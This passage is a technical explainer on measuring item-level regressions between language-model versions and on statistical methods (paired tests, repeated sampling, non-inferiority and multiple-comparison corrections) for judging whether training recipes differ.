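An item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the opposite is a positive flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used these terms for image classifiers, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied them to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. Both papers calculate the negative flip rate by dividing the number of negative flips by the total number of items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of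 items that the old model got right. The 100 losses in the example give a rate of 10% by the first definition and 16.7% by the second.

### What one answer per item can show

Suppose both models have a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. If each answers once, the old model will be right and the new one wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of comparisons. The reverse happens equally often, so the item seems to change 42% of the time although nothing has changed. For a constant pass rate *p*, the chance of a false negative flip is *p*(1 − *p*):

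| Pass rate of both models | Apparent loss | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 98% | 2% | 2% |

If two models each have a 90% chance of solving each item in the same half of a 1,000-item benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each of the other items, comparing their results would show about 90 apparent losses and 90 apparent gains.

Single answers also miss real losses. If an item's pass rate falls from 90% to 50%, one answer from each model will show a loss 45% of the time, no change 50% of the time and a gain 5% of the time.

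Guessing on multiple-choice tests also makes some answers flip between right and wrong by chance. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models item by item before and after post-training, and subtracted the flips they expected from guessing. A model that scores 80% on questions with four options has probably guessed 6.7% of the items correctly. Their formula multiplies that share by the model's error rate after post-training, so if accuracy stays at 80%, it predicts that 1.3% of items will go from right to wrong by chance. But a model that guesses again on the items it guessed correctly will get three quarters of them wrong, which is 5% of all items. The correction may therefore be too small, and some of the forgetting they report may be chance.

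Repeatable answers don't solve the problem either. Xie and colleagues finetuned BERT, an early language model, on seven classification tasks, then changed only the training seed. Average accuracy went from 84.6% to 84.1%, but 4.3% of items were negative flips, meaning the first model got them right and the second got them wrong. The rate ranged from 2.0% to 11.4% across tasks. These classifiers give the same answer every time, so the flips came from differences between training runs. A majority vote of five models cut the rate to 1.9%.

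### Fifty answers per item

Xu and Wu separated lasting changes from answer-sampling noise by asking each model every question 50 times. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same settings on 500 items from SuperGPQA, 100 from Omni-MATH hard and all 300 from IFBench. This produced 135,000 answers and nine comparisons, one for each pair of versions on each benchmark.

A Fisher exact test was applied to the 100 answers for each item and pair of versions. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the version made no difference. If one version is right 45 times out of 50 and the other 30 times, that probability is about 0.001. Because hundreds of items were tested, the threshold was set to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items at or below 5%. An item counted as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate also shifted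 by at least 20 points.

Then they checked the whole procedure. They pooled each item's 100 answers, dealt them out at random to the two versions and repeated the classification, 1,000 times over. In all nine comparisons, at least 95% of these shuffles produced no reliable changes at all. The table gives the results for the two successive upgrades, with the last four columns as shares of items:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score | Better | Worse | No meaningful change | Unclear |
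|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |

All nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. Omni-MATH had the largest rise, 7.3 points, with 17 of its 100 problems getting reliably better and 6 getting reliably worse. When IFBench fell by 3.9 points, 40 of its 300 prompts got reliably worse and 20 got reliably better. Subtracting the share of items that got worse from the share that got better doesn't give the change in score, because items change by different amounts and the score also includes items whose change was unclear.

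The result doesn't depend much on the 20-point minimum. With a minimum of 25 points, the losses in the first Omni-MATH comparison drop from 6 problems to 3, but all nine comparisons still have both gains and losses. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they involve only three models and the change from GPT-5.4 to Sol combines the other two changes. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which these models' scores could still change noticeably, so we expect smaller shares on a test like MMLU-Pro, where scores on most items no longer differ between models.

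Some of the unevenness is related to question difficulty. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the SuperGPQA score rose by 3.8 points overall, but it rose by 8.4 points on questions the benchmark labels easy and by only 0.1 points on those it labels hard.

To simulate testing with a single answer, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items seemed to go from right to wrong. Of these, 87 were reliable losses, 54 were unclear, 26 had no meaningful change, and 8 had reliably improved. Most of the 202 reliable losses did not appear as losses in the single answers, since 105 showed no flip and 10 looked like gains.

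### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check. It has 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*). Strict scoring checks the model's answer as written. Loose scoring also checks cleaned-up copies and passes the answer if any version satisfies the constraint.

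The method comes from IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its program can remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, and the last line. Every combination of these steps, including none, gives eight versions of each answer. Suppose a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts this line in bold fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The same applies if it opens with "Sure, here it is:" when the user wanted only the text. But loose scoring can also pass answers that break the rules, such as an essay that meets its word limit only after the program deletes the first line. The paper therefore treats the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

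Xu and Wu scored the same IFBench answers both ways:

| IFBench | Strict | Loose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.0 |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. The number of answers that failed both checks barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534 out of 15,000, while the number that failed only the strict check rose from 771 to 1,352. Nearly all of the net loss was therefore in exact compliance with the requested format. The upgrade could break a company's software if it reads the model's output automatically, while a person reading the same answers might not notice a difference.

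A change in answer format can also look like lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues inspected individual answers and found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a Python program. Other models gave a number instead of the option letter the test required. The scoring program may count such items as forgotten even if the model has retained the knowledge.

The team in the example could rescore its existing instruction-following answers under both strict and loose scoring, with no new training or sampling. Some IFEval prompts require the model to finish with an exact phrase and write nothing after it. If training on the new preference pairs has led the model to add a closing line such as "I may be wrong about this", it will fail those prompts under strict scoring and pass under loose scoring. The strict result is correct here because the user asked for nothing after the phrase,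 but the team could use the comparison to see what to fix.

### The reliable change index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had earlier studied open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each benchmark item as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements:

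index = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*<sub>diff</sub>

*S*<sub>diff</sub> = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the item's pass rates under the old and new models. Each model has its own standard error of measurement (SEM). SD is the standard deviation of the model's pass rates across items, and *r* is the reliability of those pass rates, estimated by splitting the answers to each item into two halves and correlating the two sets of pass rates. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

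Each model answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The standard errors (SEMs) of a question's pass rate were 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1, which gives a standard error of 0.085 for the difference between them (*S*<sub>diff</sub>). A question's pass rate has to change by 1.96 times that, or 0.167, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a change of two answers out of ten is enough.

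That threshold is too low for moderately difficult items. For an item with a constant 50% pass rate, the number of correct answers will differ by two or more in about half of all comparisons. The index uses the same error term for every item, and the many items that a model always or never solves lower it. Xu and Wu's item-by-item test avoids this problem.

The main finding still holds for the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The score rose by 2.8 points, while 306 items got better and 254 got worse. On at least half of these 560 items, the share of correct answers changed by 90 percentage points or more, which is far too much for answer-sampling noise to explain. The Llama results are harder to use because the paper's figures imply 426 changed items in some places and 591 in others.

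Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that Qwen's 254 losses were below the chance limit of 299. The shuffle worked in blocks, and seems to have swapped an item's ten old answers with its ten new ones. Such a swap turns a loss into a gain, but the item still counts as changed. The check therefore tests whether losses outnumber gains, and can't show that the losses were noise. The reported limit fits this reading, because random swaps of 560 changed items would produce 280 losses on average and more than about 299 only 5% of the time. Xu and Wu mixed the individual answers, so their check does test for noise.

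For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with single answers at temperature 0. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). They flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change by the index. The abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged items, but the 83 items are only about 5% of those. Both rates assume that the index is correct. Since the index flags too many middling items, some of the 179 missed changes were probably not real.

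### From product versions to training changes

Neither study can identify what caused the losses. Two product versions may differ in their data, objectives, size and much else. As the BERT experiment showed, changing the seed can also produce lasting flips. A team would therefore have to train each recipe several times before attributing the loss of particular items to its new data.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, come closer to the team's question, because they compared recipes that differ in one deliberate respect. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, with and without replay, which mixes the model's earlier correct answers back into training. For each problem, they defined the gain as the rise from the starting pass rate to the best at any checkpoint, and the loss as the fall from that best to the final pass rate. The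 average gain minus the average loss equals the net change in score. One model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, had these results in mathematics:

| | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Gain | +15.1 | +9.3 |
| Loss | −7.7 | −1.7 |
| Final score | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 42.7% | 57.8% |

With replay, the model learned less but forgot much less, and it could still solve many more of the problems if given enough attempts. Replay seems to do nothing if you compare only the final scores, which differ by 0.2 points, as in the team's example. A different random seed could easily produce a 0.2-point difference, but the 15-point difference in the last row is much harder to explain that way.

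These losses include problems that the model learned and then forgot during the same run, so they are not quite negative flips. Noise also inflates them, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. This error adds the same amount to the gain and to the loss, and can make a steadily improving model appear to forget problems. Shen and colleagues sampled 160 answers per problem in some evaluations, and corrected for this error by choosing the best checkpoint with half of the answers and measuring it with the other half.

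### When the net score is enough

The net score is the right criterion when items are interchangeable examples of one skill. If a company wants a model to solve new arithmetic problems, and each solution is worth the same, it should prefer the model that solves more of them. It doesn't matter that the new model fails some test problems the old one solved, because customers will bring different problems. A reliable change on one item is weak evidence of how the model will do on new problems unless they have something in common with that item.

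Avoiding losses can also mean giving up too many gains. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions most likely to be negative flips back to the old model. This repairs some losses but also gives up correct answers that only the new model would have produced. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems.

The net score is a poor criterion when particular items matter. Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. A business that has built a product around certain answers may care more about keeping them than about gaining others. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a way to train a new version to stay compatible with the old one, which cut negative flips (items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) by up to 40%.

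Losses with a common cause also matter, because they will recur on questions outside the test. If the team's new model gets worse mostly on prompts that ask for an exact ending, it will probably also do worse for users who make similar requests. If the losses have nothing in common, the net score is a better guide to how the model will do on new requests.

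## How to test whether two versions differ

Showing that one model is better than another requires enough items and, if the models sample their answers, several answers per item. Comparing training recipes also requires several runs of each recipe. The tests below compare two models first, then recipes.

### Comparing two models item by item

A gap between two models' scores is stronger evidence of a real difference when both models answer the same questions. In Wang's example, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, but last year's exam may just have been easier.

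A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models on each item. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the old and new models' scores on item *i*, with means *ā* and *b̄*. The difference on item *i* deviates from the average difference by (*bᵢ* − *b̄*) − (*aᵢ* − *ā*). Squaring this and averaging over the items gives

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*). When the models tend to get the same questions right, the covariance is positive, and the difference between their average scores varies less than it would if they had answered separate sets of questions.

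Here is a test of ten items:

| Items | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old model gets 6 of the 10 items right and the new one gets 7, so their variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Both models are right on the same 5 items, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.08. The paired variance is 0.24 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.29. The last column gives the same result, since the squared differences average 0.3 and subtracting the square of the mean difference (0.01) leaves 0.29. The standard error is √(0.29/10), or 17 points, compared with 21 points without pairing.

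For right-or-wrong items, the paired variance is (gains + losses) − (gains − losses)², with both as shares of all items. The noise therefore depends on how many items changed. A rise from 600 to 620 right answers out of 1,000 can be weak or strong evidence:

| | Standard error of the difference | Rise / standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.2 points | 0.9 |
| Paired, 120 gains and 100 losses | 1.5 points | 1.3 |
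| Paired, 20 gains and no losses | 0.4 points | 4.5 |

When few items change, an exact test such as the one-sided McNemar test is safer than a standard error. It assumes that the two models are equally good, so each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and calculates the chance of seeing at least as many gains as were observed. That chance is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, for 20 gains and no losses, and about 10% for 120 gains and 100 losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the test in the other direction, to detect whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate.

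When only the average scores are available, you can estimate the paired standard error of the difference with a rule of thumb that Wang suggests after comparing many pairs of models. If two models have similar accuracy and answer each question once, it is about the same as the standard error of one score. For 500 questions and scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points. The rule understates the noise when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test.

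### Questions that come in groups

These calculations assume that items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The correction subtracts the average difference from each item's difference, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's total. It then adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of items to get the standard error of the average difference.

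Suppose the ten items above come from five passages, with items 1 and 2 on the first, 3 and 4 on the second, and so on. The passage totals are −0.2, −0.2, −1.2, 1.8 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 4.8. The standard error rises from 17 points to √4.8/10, or 22 points, because both gains came from the same passage.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller applied the correction to a single model's score, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.05, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88. An honesty benchmark that asks the same question in several wordings needs the same correction.

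### More answers per item

Pairing cancels the difficulty that two models find in the same questions. It doesn't cancel answer-sampling noise, but averaging several answers per item reduces it. Wang estimated the effect of both methods on HumanEval's 164 problems, for typical pairs of models:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
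| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

The two methods work best together because they remove different parts of the noise. If half of the variance comes from the questions and half from the answers, removing either half reduces the standard error by only about 30%, but removing most of both makes it very small.

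The last column applies to the observed difference. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, which is about 3 to 6 points in the last row.

Wang also reanalysed a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, scored on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a *z*-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. If all the noise had come from sampling answers, averaging five independent results would have multiplied the *z*-score by √5, to 3.8. The observed 3.5 is close to that, which fits Wang's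 estimate that question noise was small in this comparison. This is good evidence that the two runs differ over that stretch of training, but one run per recipe is not enough to show that the recipes differ.

The benefit of more answers runs out when question noise dominates. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((*ω*² + (*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²)/*K*) / *n*)

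Here *n* is the number of items, *K* is the number of answers per item, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² are the two models' answer variances, and *ω*² is the variance of the true difference from item to item. Miller's example has 198 items. Each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, so each answer variance is 1/6 and *ω*² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The smallest detectable difference is 12.9 points with one answer per item and 6.8 with ten, and no number of answers could bring it below 5.7. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because the paper uses 1/9 for *ω*², which doesn't follow from its assumptions. Because of the same error, the paper estimates that detecting 3 points takes 969 items when there is no answer noise, but the correct figure is about 730.

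If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, a developer can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score for that question. This removes answer noise without repeated sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. In one of the paper's examples, lowering it to 0 triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

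### When the average answer is the wrong measure

An average score measures how often a single answer is right, but some systems sample many answers and take the most common one. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 90% of the time on every question. In such a system, both models approach 100% as the number of samples grows, and the 30-point gap disappears.

When a program can reliably check solutions, the model with the lower average score can solve more problems over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but with enough attempts the first solves every problem and the second still solves half. Post-training can raise the average but reduce the number of problems solved over many attempts when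 it makes a model's answers more consistent and less varied, so a team whose product uses a checker should compare success over many attempts.

With enough answers, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant. If one model answers each of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 61% of the time, repeating the questions enough times will establish the 1-point difference, but the team still has to decide whether 1 point matters.

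### Comparing two recipes

To compare recipes, the team has to treat each run's score as one observation and calculate the standard error from the spread among runs.

Pairing sometimes helps here too. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses comparisons in which both sides use the same *n* seeds. If both have a run-to-run standard deviation of *σ*, and their scores have a correlation of *ρ* across seeds, then

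variance of the mean difference = 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *n*

With a correlation of 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance in the difference between the two versions. With no correlation, pairing doesn't change that variance, and with a negative correlation, pairing increases it. Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 seeds in an economic simulator where a program learns tax policy. The correlations were probably high because the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the program settles on, whether or not it can also pay a basic income.

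A seed may have no such lasting effect on a language model. When two datasets differ, the same shuffling seed puts different examples in each position. In reinforcement learning, the two models soon generate different answers, and each learns from its own.

Pairing makes more sense when both sides of a comparison share a starting model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn another model's internal activations into readable text. They finetuned with five seeds, then continued from each finetuned model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. Within each seed, they subtracted the score before DPO from the score after it. The score for recovering the gist of a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across seeds. The score for recovering details rose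 by 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.009. A model that got a lucky finetuning seed will probably still score well after DPO, so the subtraction removes that luck from the comparison.

The team in the example could finetune several starting models, then train two versions of each, one on the old preference pairs and one on the new. If it uses one starting model, its conclusion applies only to that model.

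In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also reported differences by seed. They compared their reinforcement learning method, VEP-RL, with an existing one, DAPO, on 14 benchmarks. All runs started from the same model, and the seed controlled the order of the data and the sampling of answers during training.

| Average score | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Standard deviation |
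|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 84.64 | 84.18 | 84.79 | 0.32 |
| VEP-RL | 87.88 | 87.88 | 87.29 | 0.34 |
| Difference | 3.24 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 0.61 |

If the runs were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of about √(0.32² + 0.34²), or 0.47. The observed value was higher because DAPO had its best score and VEP-RL its worst with seed 44. Three seeds are far too few to show that sharing seeds does harm, but these results show no sign that it helped.

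Pairing also leaves fewer independent numbers for estimating the noise. A 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way with three pairs, but only 2.78 with two separate groups of three. Xiao and colleagues report a paired interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points, while an unpaired calculation from the same scores gives 2.4 to 3.9. With three seeds per recipe, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above roughly 0.6. The team should choose the method before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to report whichever interval looks better.

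### Many benchmarks and many recipes

If a training change does nothing and the team tests it on ten independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. With five such changes, the chance is 92%.

Two standard corrections start by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest of *m* values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first value above its threshold and accepts the ones before it as findings. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest value with 0.05 × *i*/*m* and accepts every value up to the last one at or below its threshold. This keeps the expected share of false findings among those accepted at or below 5%, if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

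Suppose the four smallest of ten *p*-values are these, and the other six are above 0.05:

| *p*-value | Holm threshold | Accepted | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | Yes | 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.006 | 0.0056 | No | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0063 | No | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.019 | 0.0071 | No | 0.020 | Yes |

Holm's method suits a claim that the team will publish or build on. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which benchmarks to investigate further, where one false lead does little harm. The team can also avoid most of the problem by naming honesty as its main outcome in advance, then testing it at the full 5% level and correcting only the claims about the other nine benchmarks.

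### Choosing the best of several runs

Comparing the best of ten models trained on the new data with a single model trained on the old data gives the new data an unfair advantage. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3 points, the new data would appear to add about 0.46 points on average even if it had no effect.

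The chosen model may really be better than the other nine, and the team can find out by scoring it on new items. But to make a claim about the recipe, the team has to use the mean of all ten runs.

Some methods estimate how much picking the highest-scoring candidate inflates its score. In four sets of experiments on model-rewritten instructions, Hu and Tang predicted inflation of 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points and observed 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. Their formula overestimated the inflation where many candidates tied for first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a correction for the winner's score in simulated leaderboards. The correction reduced the inflation, but models 0.5 points apart were still hard to rank.

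Selection can also hide an improvement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a team that picks the best of several models on one set of items and later tests an update to it. If the team reuses those items, the old model's score is inflated by the luck that helped it get picked, so the update's gain tends to look smaller than it is. In the paper's experiments, this lowered the measured gain by 1.07 to 1.75 points. Reusing the items saves evaluations, though, because the team already has the old model's results. With 256 new evaluations, it can score the update on 256 old items, or both models on 128 new ones.

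Chen and Li prove that an exact McNemar test on the reused items still accepts a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, provided the team fixed the update's recipe before seeing those results. The proof doesn't cover a team that trains several updates and uses the same items to pick the best one. Their main experiments also didn't show that reusing items led to better decisions than new items did for the same number of evaluations.

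### When a difference is not significant

The new data may have done harm even if a team finds no significant drop on its knowledge tests, because a small test can miss a large loss. To show that there was no serious harm, the team has to state a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and show that the true loss is probably smaller.

This is a non-inferiority test. At the 5% level, the new model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference is above minus the margin. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the new model loses 7% of the items and gains 6%:

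| Items | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly worse | Loss below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 | −3.2 to 1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Shown |

With 1,000 items, the drop isn't significant, but the true loss could easily be more than 2 points. With 10,000 items, the new model is clearly worse, but by an amount the team has said it can accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports real examples of the second case. For each of twelve models, an equivalence test showed that the English and Korean scores were within 10 points of each other, though four of the models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

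Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined claims that compressing a model's weights leaves its quality unchanged. None of 16 published claims stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates the items needed for an equivalence test as

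*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √(share of items that differ) / margin)²

For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 items. If the versions are truly equal, that many items gives an 80% chance of passing each side of the test separately, but only a 60% chance of passing both. Singh describes 80% as the chance of passing the whole test, but reaching that takes about 3,780 items. The formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only one side.

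The number of items needed depends on how many answers change between the two versions, not on how hard the questions are. Compression typically changed 14% of results on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, so MMLU needs almost three times as many items even though GPQA is harder. Preference tuning may change a larger or smaller share, so a team would need to measure that share on its own models.

A team has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick a margin wide enough for almost any result to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' internal activity, tested for equivalence within 7 points. A reviewer suggested that margin after the results were known, so the paper rightly calls the test exploratory.

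### A procedure for a small team

Suppose the team can afford three preference-tuning runs on each dataset.

1. Before training, the team writes down its main outcome (honesty), the smallest gain worth having (2 points) and the largest loss it will accept on the other benchmarks (also 2 points). It also fixes the seeds and the number of runs.

2. It trains one model on each dataset and scores both on the same items with the same set-up. Ten answers to each of 200 honesty questions come to 2,000 answers per model, far fewer than one pass through MMLU takes. The team saves every result with the item's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes what happens otherwise: its researchers had results on 5,000 items but had not linked them across conditions, so they had to test for equivalence with three averages per condition.

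3. It calculates the paired difference in honesty, with a correction for grouped questions. If the whole interval is below 2 points, it stops. This will sometimes discard good data because of an unlucky run, but it saves four training runs. The team can also stop scoring early once the remaining items could no longer change the verdict. Chen and Li avoided up to 71% of evaluations this way on updates that made the model worse. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant is different, because it raises the rate of false findings.

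4. If the gain looks useful, the team trains two more models on each dataset and reports all six. Say the honesty scores are 50.1, 49.4 and 50.6 with the old data and 55.8, 56.9 and 55.3 with the new. The mean gain is 6.0 points, and its standard error from the spread among runs is 0.59, which gives a 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.6 on these 200 questions. To generalise to other questions, the team also averages each item's results over the three runs and calculates the paired standard error over items. If that is 1.5 points, the combined standard error is √(0.59² + 1.5²), or 1.6, and the interval widens to about 2.8 to 9.1. Adding the variances counts some answer noise twice, so the interval is slightly too wide.

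5. It runs a non-inferiority test on each of the other benchmarks. These tests need no Holm correction, because the team will keep the data only if all of them pass. Suppose instruction following falls by 4.0 points, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5. The 90% interval is −4.9 to −3.1 even before the team allows for the choice of questions, so the new data fails. The team has good evidence that the data makes its model more honest, and it still has to fix the loss in instruction following before it adopts the data.

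## How to build a less noisy summary of many benchmarks

Testing every benchmark separately is practical when a team has one new dataset to judge, but a team choosing among forty recipes usually wants a single score to rank them by. Several methods can make that score less noisy.

### Selecting subtasks

Some parts of a benchmark may separate models well while others add mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio (the spread of scores between models divided by the variation among one model's late checkpoints) for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They then built a smaller test by adding subjects one at a time, from the highest ratio down. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training corpora that small and large models put in the same order. It was 2.6 points higher with the top 16 subjects than with the whole benchmark. On AutoBencher, a set of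 questions written by a language model, it was 5 points higher with six subtasks than with the full set.

The gains of 2.6 and 5 points are modest, equal to about 8 and 15 of the 300 pairs of corpora, and part of them may be luck in the choice of subjects. A team that copies the method should check its subset on models that weren't used to select it. The smaller test takes less compute to run, but the team first has to score many models on the full benchmark to get the ratios.

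Heineman and colleagues also found that some benchmarks had a higher ratio with only a tenth of their questions. Smaller tests aren't necessarily better, because the ratio leaves out question-sampling noise, and with few questions the spread between models depends more on which questions are included.

### Averaging late checkpoints

Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a team can average the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. Heineman and colleagues tried this when they used models with 60 million weights to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. For the average of 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.7% when they averaged the small models' checkpoints, and to 71.3% when they also averaged the large models' checkpoints. Decision accuracy changed less on single benchmarks. Among 16 knowledge tests, it rose on ten, fell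 slightly on five and stayed the same on one. Averaging did not change the figures for programming and mathematics, probably because those tests had results for only one checkpoint.

Averaging scores from late checkpoints requires more scoring but no extra training, and it reduces only the noise between checkpoints, not between runs. Suppose a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs and 0.4 between the late checkpoints of one run. Averaging five checkpoints lowers the total standard deviation from 0.64 to 0.53 at best, while averaging the final scores of five separate runs would lower it to 0.29. In a short preference-tuning run, the score may still be rising at the end, in which case the average understates the final model's score.

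In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) from Renmin University and Ant Group try to steady scores during pretraining by averaging the model's weights instead of its scores. At each evaluation point, they average each weight over the last few checkpoints and test the resulting model. Training continues from the unmerged checkpoint, so the run doesn't change. On mathematics and programming problems, they also sample 16 answers to each problem and count it as solved if any of them is right, a measure called pass@16.

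They judged stability by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if the order looks random. These are averages over four mathematics and programming benchmarks:

| Model size (weights) | One checkpoint, one answer | Five merged checkpoints | Pass@16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
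| 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

(The paper prints 0.56 for the smallest model's pass@16, but the four values behind it average 0.71.)

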